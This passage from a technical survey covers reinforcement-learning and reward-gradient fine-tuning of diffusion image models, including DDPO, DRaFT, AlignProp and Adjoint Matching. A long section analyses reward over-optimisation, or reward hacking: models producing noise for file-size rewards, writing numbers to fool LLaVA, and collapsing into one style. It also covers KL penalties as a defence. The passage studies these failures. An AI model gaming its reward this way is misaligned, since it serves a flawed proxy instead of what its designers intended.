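*FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adapts Flow-GRPO, AWM and DiffusionNFT to few-step models within one program, so the three methods share code for generating images and computing rewards. For all three, simply inserting the average velocity into the original loss gave worse results on GenEval2, a held-out test. With the proper conversion, the versions of DiffusionNFT generally reached high rewards in relatively few iterations, although each iteration could take longer. Some variants that estimate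 the velocity with an auxiliary network instead often lost more quality on held-out tests. When a reward was differentiable and its gradient was practical to compute, methods that used this gradient directly did better than any of the three.

### Why did DDPO beat RWR?

AWM approximates the likelihood in the same way as RWR, yet it learns faster than Flow-GRPO, which uses exact step probabilities. The approximation therefore can't by itself explain why RWR lost in 2023. The argument about noisy targets supports this conclusion, since it implies that exact step probabilities give roughly the same gradient on average as the denoising loss with signed advantages.

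The two remaining differences between DDPO and RWR are that DDPO trained on fresher images and that it learned from below-average images as well as good ones. The earlier comparisons suggest that both mattered, but they can't show how much each contributed. A direct test would repeat the 2023 experiment with RWR generating 256 images per round, once with its usual positive weights and once with signed advantages. If the signed version performed as well as DDPO, exact likelihoods would explain little of the gap between DDPO and RWR.

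Step likelihoods are still useful. They give an exact importance ratio for each step when training reuses images, whereas forward-process methods have to estimate a ratio or do without one. They also make it possible to reward individual steps, as DenseGRPO does. A forward-process method discards the trajectory and adds fresh noise to the finished image, which doesn't show whether an early step or a late one improved the image.

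## If the reward can be differentiated, why use a policy gradient?

The methods described so far use only the score of each image, but many rewards can also provide a gradient that shows how to change the image to raise its score. The LAION aesthetic predictor, PickScore and ImageReward, for example, are neural networks, so we can differentiate their scores with respect to every pixel.

If the reward can be differentiated, a program can use the reward's gradient during sampling to push each image towards a higher score, without changing the model's weights. Or it can pass the gradient back through the denoising steps to train those weights.

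### Steering the sampler

Classifier guidance, the earliest version of the first approach, adds the gradient of a classifier's output to each denoising step. The gradient must be computed on noisy images, but the aesthetic predictor was trained on clean ones. Universal guidance avoids this mismatch by scoring the clean image that the diffusion model predicts at each step.

Black and colleagues compared universal guidance with DDPO on the prompt "wolf", using 50 images per method and the aesthetic predictor as the reward:

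| Method | Average aesthetic score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.95 | 0.03 |
| Universal guidance | 6.14 | 0.05 |
| DDPO after 20,000 reward queries | 6.63 | 0.03 |

Universal guidance took almost two minutes per image on an A100 GPU, while ordinary sampling from the DDPO model took four seconds. But DDPO has to be trained first, and generating 20,000 training images at four seconds each takes 22 GPU hours, not counting the updates. Universal guidance could make about 670 images in that time, so it may still take less compute for someone who wants a few dozen images. The test also covers only one prompt, and its guidance settings were those recommended for style transfer rather than tuned for this reward.

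One weakness of scoring predicted clean images, Clark and colleagues point out, is that these images are blurred at high noise levels, unlike those the reward model was trained on. Direct Optimization of Diffusion Latents (DOODL) instead scores the finished image and uses the gradient to adjust the starting noise. Clark and colleagues' version makes 20 adjustments and is about 60 times slower than ordinary sampling. Both methods must repeat their work for every new image.

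### Backpropagating into the weights

Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), Clark and colleagues' own method, trains the model instead. With a deterministic sampler, the prompt, the starting noise and the parameters θ completely determine the finished image. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing derivatives in neural networks, can therefore work backwards from the reward to θ. If f is one denoising step, then

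dx_(t-1)/dθ = ∂f/∂θ + (∂f/∂x_t) · dx_t/dθ.

The first term is the direct effect of θ on this step. The second is the effect of θ on all earlier steps, passed on through this one. In the earlier two-step example, this method gives the exact gradient of 1.5 every time, with 1 coming from the last step and 0.5 from the first.

Differentiating the reward through the whole sampling process takes a lot of memory, because backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every network layer at every step. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) estimates that Stable Diffusion needs about 20 gigabytes for one step on one image, or about a terabyte for 50 steps. Training only LoRA matrices halves this, and gradient checkpointing then reduces it to 15 gigabytes. With checkpointing, the program stores only some of the intermediate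 results and recomputes the rest by running the network again during the backward pass, which takes extra computation. DRaFT stores just the latent image at the start of each step, about three megabytes for the whole trajectory.

Checkpointing doesn't solve the other problem, which Fan and Lee had warned about. A derivative can grow extremely large over a long chain of steps. If every step multiplied a small change by 1.2, a change in the first of 50 steps would grow more than 7,000-fold by the end. Clark and colleagues found that gradients did grow very large over long chains. *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) also describes reward backpropagation as widely used but unstable. The low variance in the two-step example therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to 50 steps.

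Clark and colleagues' solution is to stop early. DRaFT-K backpropagates through only the last K steps and treats the image before them as fixed. In the two-step example, K = 1 would give a gradient of 1 instead of 1.5, which is biased but points the right way. Truncation saves computation, and it also gave better results for the same number of updates. These are average HPSv2 scores after training on that reward:

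| Method | HPSv2 |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 0.270 |
| DRaFT, all 50 steps | 0.303 |
| Last 10 steps | 0.343 |
| Last 5 steps | 0.350 |
| Last step | 0.347 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.354 |
| ReFL | 0.343 |

DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") also uses only the last step, but it makes two copies of the finished image, adds a little fresh noise to each, denoises them, and sums the gradients. Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), an earlier method, stops at a random step near the end, predicts the clean image in one step, and scores that prediction.

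Training on the last step, which only removes faint noise, can change what the picture shows because the model uses the same weights at every step. When Clark and colleagues used the trained weights just at the end of sampling, the pictures did not change substantially unless those weights covered at least the last 10 to 20 steps.

Prabhudesai and colleagues, by contrast, got better results from a random K than from K = 1 or K = 10. Their method, AlignProp, draws K between 0 and 50 for each update, so early steps sometimes receive a gradient too. With HPSv2 as the reward, random K averaged 3.30 on their scale, against 3.14 for K = 10 and 2.91 for K = 1. Clark and colleagues found K = 1 slightly better than K = 10 on the same reward model. The two groups used different prompts, training lengths and versions of Stable Diffusion, so the best K probably depends on the rest of the setup. Both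 groups got better results from truncation than from backpropagating through every step. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' tests, full backpropagation collapsed within two epochs, producing the same image for every prompt, although Clark and colleagues' full version still raised HPSv2 from 0.270 to 0.303. *Text2Stereo* (2025), which uses AlignProp to train a model to make stereo image pairs, also warns about collapse.

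Few-step models avoid much of this trouble because their chains are short. *FP4 Explore, BF16 Train* (2026) lists several projects that train such models with reward gradients. This approach did best in Lin and colleagues' comparison.

### How much faster than DDPO?

Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT was more than 200 times faster than DDPO on the aesthetic reward. Their graph compares the two by number of reward queries. DDPO needed 50,000 queries to reach a score of 7.4, so a ratio of 200 at that score would mean about 250 queries for DRaFT.

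Based on published running times, DDPO used roughly 21 times as much compute as DRaFT. A complete DRaFT run on the animal prompts makes 2,000 updates on four images each and takes about 1.5 hours on four TPU v4 chips, or 6 chip hours. DDPO took about four hours for 50,000 images on the 32 chips of a v4-64 pod, or 128 chip hours. The ratio would be higher if DRaFT stopped at 7.4, but part of the difference may come from hardware use and DRaFT's use of LoRA.

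Prabhudesai and colleagues ran both kinds of method on the same four A100 GPUs. After 100 epochs, the average rewards on prompts left out of training were:

| Method | Aesthetic score, new animals | HPSv2, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 5.64 | 2.86 |
| RWR | 6.04 | 2.91 |
| DDPO | 6.82 | 2.93 |
| AlignProp | 8.71 | 3.32 |

AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. The original model already scored 2.74 on the training prompts, so this comparison covers only the first small part of training. People also preferred AlignProp's images to DDPO's 82% of the time for quality and 64% of the time for fit to the prompt, based on 500 responses to each question. But AlignProp had raised the reward much further than DDPO by then, so this result doesn't show which method gives better images at the same reward.

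These comparisons all use DDPO and predate the faster forward-process methods, so the present gap may be smaller.

### Fine-tuning as a control problem

DRaFT and AlignProp keep raising the reward until someone ends the run. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the model toward the reward-tilted distribution, which balances the reward against the pretrained model.

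They treat sampling as a moving object that one can steer at a cost. At each moment, a control u pushes the noisy image off the pretrained model's course. Training maximises

E [ r(x_0) − ½ ∫ ‖u(x_t, t)‖² dt ].

With a random sampler, the average penalty for steering equals the KL divergence between the new trajectories and the pretrained ones if both start from the same noise distribution.

That condition causes a problem. Suppose half of all starting noises lead only to photographs, with a reward of 5, and half only to drawings, with a reward of 6. The tilted distribution (with λ = 1) contains 73% drawings. But no practical amount of steering turns a trajectory from the first half into a drawing, so the share of drawings stays at 50%.

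The solution is to add so much noise during training that the finished image no longer depends on the starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this a memoryless schedule. For the straight path used in flow matching, it is

σ_t = √(2t / (1 − t)).

This is the a = √2 schedule from the previous section, which has about twice as much noise as Flow-GRPO's. The theorem implies that even perfect training with Flow-GRPO's KL penalty wouldn't produce exactly the tilted distribution.

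Adjoint Matching also avoids backpropagating through the model it is training. It computes the reward gradient at the finished image and carries it back to each noisy image x_t using derivatives of the pretrained network only. Call the result g_t. The new network then learns, by ordinary squared error, to predict

v_target = v_pretrained − (t / (1 − t)) · g_t.

The minus sign appears because the velocity points towards the noise. An exact gradient would also contain terms from the changes made so far in training. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) explains that without these terms, g_t is generally not the true gradient, but the best possible model stays the same.

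Domingo-Enrich and colleagues trained a flow-matching model on ImageReward and evaluated it with other scores. They gave each method roughly the same training time. Diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt, and these results come from sampling without added noise:

| Method | HPSv2 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.9 | 18.2 | 56.5 |
| ReFL | 23.1 | 19.1 | 32.7 |
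| DRaFT, last step | 24.4 | 19.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT, all 40 steps | 24.1 | 19.5 | 36.5 |
| Adjoint Matching, low reward weight | 23.3 | 19.6 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, high reward weight | 24.5 | 19.8 | 37.2 |

At nearly the same HPSv2 score, Adjoint Matching with a high reward weight kept more diversity than DRaFT with one step, but still lost about a third of the original model's diversity. The experiment didn't include a policy gradient method.

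### Rewards without a useful gradient

All these methods need a differentiable reward, so researchers sometimes build one. Standard JPEG software isn't differentiable, so Clark and colleagues wrote a differentiable version and rewarded images that changed little when compressed at a fixed ratio. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained a version of CLIP to stand in for the file-size reward. Both approaches produced simpler images, but each replaces an exact measurement of file size with another proxy.

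Some rewards based on object detectors can be differentiated and others can't. A detector's confidence that it sees a person is differentiable, and Clark and colleagues used it to remove people from pictures of a farmers' market. GenEval's reward isn't differentiable, because it depends on how many objects the detector finds, which changes in jumps. The text reward, which compares letters, and a person's judgment of an image can't be differentiated either. Policy gradients work with all of these rewards without modification, as do the forward-process methods. They also work when the reward model runs on another machine that returns only a number, as long as there is enough compute for the extra samples.

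### Which kind exploits a flawed reward faster?

Training with a reward gradient can lead a diffusion model directly to images that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Clark and colleagues showed this deliberately by training Stable Diffusion to draw other animals, such as a mouse, that an image classifier would label "cat". The pictures mostly kept the original animal's shape but gained cat-like textures.

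*ReDiF* (2025), which trains few-step models with reinforcement learning, argues that policy gradients are less exposed to such errors, though "not immune". Backpropagation follows the reward's gradient exactly in every sample, including directions that raise the score without improving the image. A policy gradient follows that gradient only on average, smoothed by the sampler's noise, and clipping limits each update.

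The argument is weaker than it sounds, because *ReDiF* also states that both methods estimate the same expected gradient when they use the same random sampler, so the smoothing applies to both. A real difference would have to come from the deterministic samplers that backpropagation usually uses, or from the slower and noisier progress of policy gradients. *ReDiF*'s comparison can't separate these causes, because its backpropagation runs used a deterministic sampler and a truncated backward pass. The comparison also gave both methods the same budget instead of stopping them at the same reward.

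A method can seem to prevent reward exploitation when it only delays it. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a KL penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but runs with and without the penalty exploited the reward in similar ways once they reached comparable scores. Policy gradients could also be only delaying exploitation. DDPO's pictures after 100 epochs may show less damage than AlignProp's only because their reward has risen less.

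*Explore or Converge?* (2026) attributes exploitation and lost diversity to applying one reward to all denoising steps. If so, DDPO and Flow-GRPO would be affected as well as full backpropagation. The Adjoint Matching experiments don't fit this explanation well, since DRaFT lost more diversity when it trained on only the last step than when it trained on all 40, at similar HPSv2 scores.

Reward gradients reach high scores, and the problems that come with them, in fewer updates than policy gradients. These experiments don't test whether reward gradients cause worse problems than a policy gradient at the same score, because they compare the methods at equal training time, epochs or budget.

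## How do models exploit the rewards they are trained on?

Over-optimisation, which many papers call reward hacking, happens when training keeps raising a proxy reward while what it is meant to measure gets worse. To show this, one must track both the proxy and something closer to what the designer wanted during training, and find that the second falls while the first keeps rising. A poor picture with a high score isn't enough, since the original model may have made such pictures too.

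Rewards can fail in three ways:

- **The designer specified the wrong reward.** A program measures file size without error, but nobody wants a large file with nothing in it.
- **A learned reward errs on unusual images.** It may predict people's ratings well for ordinary pictures and badly for the strange ones that training eventually produces.
- **The reward is right on average but favours one style.** Each picture may deserve its score, yet the model ends up making the same kind of picture for everyone.

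### The curve from language models

The usual picture of over-optimisation comes from work on language models. Asking people to judge outputs throughout training is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead and treated its scores, the "gold reward", as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models to predict the large model's choices, optimised a language model against one of these proxies, and plotted both scores. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell.

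Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. When the program simply generated n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gain in gold reward followed

d · (α − β · d).

With reinforcement learning it followed

d · (α − β · log d).

Here α describes how much the proxy helps at first, and β how quickly its errors offset that benefit. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the first formula peaks at a gain of 2.5 when d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave higher gold rewards.

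So a flawed reward can still be useful up to a point. The fitted numbers don't carry over to images, and neither does the horizontal axis, because the KL divergence between two distributions of finished images is intractable. Researchers who train image models usually plot scores against training steps or reward queries instead.

### Noise, and turtles with writing above them

Rewarding large files is the clearest case of a wrongly specified reward. After enough training, the model that Black and colleagues rewarded for file size produced only high-frequency noise. The JPEG program worked correctly. A recognisable animal needs some areas where neighbouring pixels are alike, such as fur or sky, and JPEG stores those areas in few bytes, so beyond a certain file size the model can increase its reward only by removing the animal.

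In a second experiment, the model exploited a learned judge's mistake. Black and colleagues trained the model on prompts of the form "n animals", where n is a number, and scored the pictures with LLaVA and BERTScore as before. The model learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

The reward depends on LLaVA's description of the image. If the prompt asks for six turtles, a description that mentions six turtles scores higher than one that mentions eight. Stable Diffusion often draws the wrong number of objects, but it can also raise the score by drawing marks that look like the word "six", if LLaVA takes them as information about the scene. The word can be misspelled as long as LLaVA still recognizes it. Presumably some early images contained letter-like marks by chance, these occasionally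 raised the score, and the policy gradient made them more common.

Errors of this kind were already known as typographic attacks. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) had shown that a written label could override an object's appearance in CLIP, which classified an apple with a paper "iPod" label as an iPod. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, so it may have inherited the weakness. A person wrote the label on the apple, whereas DDPO learned the trick from a single reward value per image.

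Black and colleagues show examples of both failures but don't report how often they occurred. Both are obvious in the images, and a simple additional check would catch each of them. A score for how well the image matches the prompt would drop sharply on pure noise, and an object detector would count eight turtles regardless of any text in the image.

### Checking one score with another

Black and colleagues also tested this quantitatively in their comparison with *DPOK*. They trained on ImageReward but scored the pictures with the LAION aesthetic predictor as well, averaging over 50 samples per prompt. On "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score dropped within 25,000 reward queries. They call this significant over-optimisation, but neither severe nor unreasonably fast, and show high-quality pictures from the same model at 20,000 queries.

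DDPO's lead over *DPOK* was also measured at that point in training, the only one for which *DPOK* reported scores, so it is unknown which method would have deteriorated first with longer training. A KL penalty like *DPOK*'s slows the rise of the reward, so it would look worst early on.

The drop in aesthetic score for the wolves is a reason to look at the pictures, but it doesn't prove exploitation. The LAION predictor ignores the prompt, so it doesn't measure whether the picture has four wolves. If ImageReward correctly gave higher scores to pictures with four separate wolves, and such pictures are more crowded and less attractive, the aesthetic score would fall without any exploitation. The error Black later admitted in his aesthetic scoring program may also have affected this test.

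A second score is useful only where its errors differ from those of the first. To see why, write the two scores as

r_1 = q + e_1 and r_2 = q + e_2,

where q is the true quality of an image and e_1 and e_2 are the errors of the two reward models. Suppose that all three vary in a bell curve and that the errors have nothing to do with quality. If training favours images with a high r_1 until its average has risen by Δ, the expected rise in true quality is

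Δ · Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e_1)),

and the expected rise in the second score is

Δ · (Var(q) + Cov(e_1, e_2)) / (Var(q) + Var(e_1)).

Suppose every variance is 1 and the first score rises by Δ = 2. True quality then rises by 1. If the two scores' errors are uncorrelated, the second score also rises by 1, and the gap of 1 between the two increases is the part of the first score's gain that is error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second score rises by 1.8 and the gap shrinks to 0.2, and if the errors are identical, there is no gap.

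(Quality never falls in this calculation. A fall requires training to reach images for which the simple assumptions fail, such as pictures so unusual that a higher score goes with lower quality.)

Many popular scores share a source of error. PickScore, the Human Preference Score (HPS) and the LAION predictor all start from CLIP's representation of an image, so they are all likely to miss anything that representation leaves out. ImageReward builds on BLIP, a different image-and-text model, which made it a better choice than PickScore to combine with the LAION predictor.

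### Extra limbs and merged bodies

Nearly all reward models seem to miss some of the same flaws in images. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro on several rewards and examined what went wrong with each. Janus-Pro generates an image piece by piece, much as a language model generates text, rather than by diffusion. But researchers use the same kinds of reward models for diffusion, and the mistakes these models make don't depend on how an image is made.

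Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and the run's scores began to collapse after about 1,200 of roughly 3,000 planned steps. Two other rewards measured fit to the prompt: an object detector called Grounding DINO, and a vision-language model trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. Training on either one produced plain scenes with the requested object in the middle. The score being trained on rose, while predicted beauty and human preference fell.

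Hong and colleagues treat such declines in other scores as a direct sign of reward hacking. This is debatable for the object detector. It may have been right about every object, and its reward didn't measure beauty, so the decline could mean that the reward was poorly chosen rather than that the model fooled the detector.

The structural artefacts are more troubling because they appeared with every reward. Hong and colleagues show tennis rackets with impossible shapes, people with duplicated limbs, and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why training didn't remove these, they collected 202 pairs of images. Each pair had one clean picture and one with artefacts for the same prompt, as judged by people. They then counted how often each reward model gave the clean picture the higher score:

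| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| Vision-language judge of fit | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 |

UnifiedReward is a vision-language model that rates both image quality and how well the image matches the prompt, while MANIQA rates only image quality. Guessing on 202 pairs would usually give an accuracy within about seven percentage points of 50%, so HPS and DeQA did no better than chance. The LAION predictor and MANIQA gave the flawed picture the higher score more often than chance would explain.

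These errors affect training differently. When the object detector finds a racket in both pictures, it gives both the same reward, so the policy gradient neither encourages nor discourages the distortion. Artefacts can then spread as a side effect of other changes. A reward model that scores flawed pictures higher reinforces the flaws if it also favours them among the pictures generated in training. The test doesn't show whether this happens, because the 202 pairs were selected and may not resemble a typical training batch.

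Training on a flawed reward does not always make a model's pictures less realistic. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o rate pictures from the WISE benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on HPS raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45 for the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro. For the 7-billion-parameter version, it lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47 but raised the aesthetic rating from 0.55 to 0.65. The smaller model evidently had enough room to improve that even a flawed reward helped. Only the larger model shows over-optimisation in these ratings, which come from another model rather than from people.

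### The same picture for every prompt

A reward that slightly favours one style can remove all the others from a model's output, even if no single score looks wrong. Suppose a group of 24 images contains 12 photographs that score 5.00 and 12 drawings that score 5.01. GRPO subtracts the mean, 5.005, from each score and divides by the standard deviation, 0.005, so every drawing gets an advantage of 1 and every photograph gets −1. The advantages would be the same if the drawings scored 6.

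In a real group, other differences between the images would increase the standard deviation and weaken this effect. But the expected reward doesn't include any incentive for variety, so even a weak effect can keep shifting the model toward drawings until it produces no photographs. The reward-tilted distribution with λ = 1 would contain 50.25% drawings, which is more in proportion to a reward difference of 0.01.

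*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting loss of variety "preference mode collapse" and introduces a benchmark, DivGenBench, to measure it. The benchmark has 3,200 prompts, divided equally among four subjects: people's identities, artistic styles, layouts, and light and tone. Each prompt specifies a property the picture should have, such as being black and white. The benchmark measures how much the pictures vary across prompts, using basic image statistics and networks that recognise faces, styles and objects.

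This differs from the usual test for diversity collapse, which compares pictures made from the same prompt with different random seeds. A model that drew one fixed picture per prompt but followed every instruction would pass DivGenBench and fail the usual test.

Chen and colleagues trained FLUX on version 2.1 of HPS with DanceGRPO and with Flow-GRPO:

| Measure | FLUX | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
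| HPS v2.1 (the training reward) | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 |
| PickScore | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.664 | 1.703 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.517 |
| Faces (lower means more varied) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 |
| Coverage of artistic styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 |
| Variety of layouts | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 |
| Variety of light and tone | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward and lost the most variety on all four measures. Its coverage of styles fell by three quarters. In the published examples, both trained models produced nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people, and gave dark or black-and-white scenes the same look as their other images.

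The PickScore and ImageReward results for these models barely changed. Both score one picture at a time, so a set of identical pictures can score as well as a varied one. GenEval indicated a problem, but it tests objects, colours and positions, not styles. Detecting this kind of failure requires a measure that evaluates many pictures together.

Chen and colleagues trace the collapse to biases in the reward model. In one example, a prompt for a minimalist picture produces a glossy, overworked image. HPS scores the image high, but a person scores it low. When Chen and colleagues add the word "realistic" to the prompt given to HPS, without changing the image, the score drops. Rescoring an image with an altered prompt may therefore be a simple way to detect such biases, though one picture doesn't show how reliable it would be. They also designed the benchmark alongside their own remedy, so confirmation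 by another group would be useful.

### Lost variety under DDPO

The original DDPO method shows a milder version of the same problem. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Alignment*, trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 to raise the CLIP score. They used three kinds of prompt and compared the Inception score before and after 25,600 reward queries:

| Prompts | Original model | DDPO | Hu and colleagues' method |
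|---|---|---|---|
| An animal and an activity | 1.318 | 1.289 | 1.313 |
| A fruit or vegetable and its colour | 1.413 | 1.332 | 1.358 |
| Two objects and their positions | 1.358 | 1.327 | 1.335 |

The lowest possible Inception score is 1, so the pictures lost part of the little variety that the score had detected. But the score measures variety poorly. It depends on a classifier that sorts pictures by what they show, so it would barely change if varied styles gave way to a single one. It can also fall just because the classifier is less sure about drawings.

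The loss is visible in the DDPO images that Hu and colleagues examined. All of the images for animal prompts had turned into cartoons, and the backgrounds for other prompts tended towards a single colour. Black and colleagues had noticed the same drift to cartoons with a different reward, which used LLaVA and BERTScore, so a bias towards cartoons in LLaVA can't be the whole explanation.

Hu and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the single reward at the end of each trajectory. If cartoons of a bear washing dishes tend to match the prompt better than photographs do, DDPO reinforces the cartoon style along with the correct content. Their method splits a trajectory into branches and trains on the best and worst image from the same branch. These images share their early denoising steps and therefore mostly their style, so style can't account for the difference in reward. Diversity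 fell less with this method on all three kinds of prompt. In a separate test of the method's parts, branching was the part that helped preserve diversity, which supports their explanation.

The same experiment shows that policy gradients aren't the only cause. On the animal prompts, DPO lowered the Inception score to 1.290, almost exactly as much as DDPO did. Fan and colleagues' policy gradient method lowered it slightly more, to 1.279.

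### Does a more precise reward make exploitation worse?

If a better training signal helps a model raise its reward, it may also help the model find the reward's mistakes. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this risk for DenseGRPO, which gives each denoising step its own reward. They tested the models they had trained on GenEval with four other scores, using pictures for DrawBench, a separate set of prompts:

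| Measure | Original model | Flow-GRPO | DenseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval (the training reward) | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| DeQA | 4.07 | 4.01 | 3.83 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.06 | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 5.39 | 5.25 | 5.33 |

Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score by 0.32 and lowered the DeQA score by 0.06. DenseGRPO raised GenEval by another 0.02 but lowered DeQA by a further 0.18. This looks like the later part of Gao and colleagues' curve, where a small gain in proxy reward comes with a large loss of quality. Deng and colleagues also show images in which DenseGRPO produced the right number of objects but rendered them less well.

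Still, the evidence that step-by-step rewards are especially dangerous is weak. The two models come from separate training runs rather than two points in the same run. DenseGRPO also had a slightly larger KL divergence from the original model, and any method that moves further from the original might lose quality. A fairer comparison would stop both runs at the same GenEval score and compare their images.

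The scores don't all agree. The LAION aesthetic predictor rated DenseGRPO's pictures slightly above Flow-GRPO's. In the runs trained on PickScore, DenseGRPO had clearly higher aesthetic scores (6.35 against 5.92) and ImageReward scores (1.41 against 1.28), but a lower DeQA score. Deng and colleagues take the aesthetic gain as a sign of robustness, but it is weak evidence because PickScore and the LAION predictor both rely on CLIP. The ImageReward gain is more persuasive.

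In Hong and colleagues' test, DeQA did no better than chance at spotting extra limbs and merged bodies. So a drop in its score points to other defects, such as blur, and a stable score doesn't mean that the anatomy is right.

### Videos that barely move

A video reward can fail in all the ways an image reward can, and it also has to account for motion. For example, Choi, Guo and colleagues' experiments produced nearly motionless videos. A still scene avoids blurred edges and objects that change shape between frames. Each frame may be excellent, so the reward can be accurate about what it measures even though the video barely moves.

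A model could also exploit the reward for motion that Choi, Guo and colleagues added. If the reward measures motion crudely, the model could score well by shaking the camera or making the background flicker, and someone would have to check for that separately.

In DanceGRPO's HunyuanVideo experiments, VideoAlign supplied both the training reward and the evaluation. A rise in the VideoAlign score therefore shows that the optimiser works, but not whether people would find the videos better. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists SoliReward, which trains video reward models to cope with unreliable labels, among the responses to reward exploitation. Better labels would reduce a reward model's errors, but a video model trained on that reward would still need to be evaluated some other way.

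### What people have judged

The most direct check is to ask people, as Chen and colleagues did in a user study. The model trained with their corrected reward had the best win rate but a lower HPS score (0.343) than DanceGRPO (0.361) and Flow-GRPO (0.367). HPS is the proxy reward, so this is what one would expect if the other two had passed the peak. The methods differ in more than how far they pushed the reward, however, so the comparison suggests a peak but doesn't measure the curve.

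Hu and colleagues showed 80 people three images, one each from the original model, DDPO and their own method, and asked which fitted the prompt best. People chose the new method most often for all three kinds of prompt. This is some evidence that its images fit the prompt better, but the test couldn't detect lost variety. Each person saw only one image per model, so a model that drew every animal as a cartoon could still win every comparison.

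To judge variety, people would have to see several pictures from each model at once and say how different they are. Fan and colleagues showed their eight raters sets of four images, but asked only about quality and fit to the prompt. To find the peak for an image model, one could save the model at regular intervals during a single training run, have people compare pictures from the different stages, and plot their preferences next to the proxy reward.

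## What limits reward exploitation, and at what cost?

The usual defence against reward exploitation is a KL penalty, which lowers the objective as the model moves away from the pretrained one. The penalty leaves the reward's mistakes in place and relies on the pretrained model rarely producing images that exploit them. Other remedies limit the size of each update, penalise only suspicious images, or change the reward.

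### Computing the penalty

Ideally, the penalty would depend only on the divergence between the fine-tuned and pretrained models' distributions of finished images. But the probability of a finished image is intractable, so Fan and colleagues penalise an upper bound on that divergence, the sum of the divergences at each denoising step.

The bound comes from comparing whole trajectories. Let p_pre be the pretrained model. The divergence between the two models' trajectories is

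KL(p_θ(τ | c) ‖ p_pre(τ | c)) = E_(τ∼p_θ) [ log p_θ(τ | c) − log p_pre(τ | c) ].

Both models start from the same noise distribution, so the terms for x_T cancel. The rest of each log-probability is a sum over steps, which gives

KL(trajectories) = Σ_t E_(x_t∼p_θ) [ KL( p_θ(x_(t-1) | x_t, c) ‖ p_pre(x_(t-1) | x_t, c) ) ].

One can also write a trajectory's probability as the probability of its finished image times the probability of the path, given that image. The same divergence then becomes

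KL(trajectories) = KL(finished images) + E_(x_0∼p_θ) [ KL(paths that end in x_0) ].

The last term can't be negative, so the divergence between the finished images is at most the sum over steps. Both models use the same variance at each step, so a step's divergence is ‖μ_θ − μ_pre‖² / (2σ_t²). Computing it requires one extra prediction from the pretrained network.

The earlier two-step example shows how loose the bound can be. Raising θ from 0 to 0.1 moves the average of x_0 by 0.15. The divergence between the old and new distributions of x_0 is 0.03, and the bound is 0.04. Suppose the model instead adds 0.2 to the mean of the first step and subtracts 0.1 from the mean of the second. The two changes cancel, so the distribution of x_0 is unchanged, but the bound is 0.10. The penalty therefore also discourages changes to the path that don't affect the result.

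The parameters affect the penalty by changing the means at each x_t and by changing which noisy images the model reaches. To save computation, Fan and colleagues include only the first effect in their gradient.

### What the penalty does to an exploit

Suppose a model produces three kinds of image: ordinary pictures, better pictures, and pictures that exploit a mistake in the reward. The best model under a KL penalty follows the reward-tilted distribution, which multiplies each pretrained probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one:

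| Kind of image | Pretrained share | Proxy reward | Share at λ = 1 | Share at λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.002 |
| Better | 0.20 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.035 |
| Exploit | 0.10 | 3 | 0.37 | 0.963 |

The exploit is already the most common kind of image at λ = 1, and it makes up about 96% of the output at λ = 0.25. A stronger penalty limits this growth, but no value of λ brings the share below its original 10%, because the exploit has the highest reward.

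The penalty works much better when the pretrained model rarely produces the exploit. If it produced the exploit once in a million images, with the other two kinds in the same proportion as before, the exploit would make up only about 0.02% of images at λ = 0.25, but still 9% at λ = 0.1. A KL penalty should therefore protect well against pure noise, which a pretrained model almost never produces, and less well against a glossy or cartoon style that the model already produces often.

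### Is a KL penalty just a way of stopping early?

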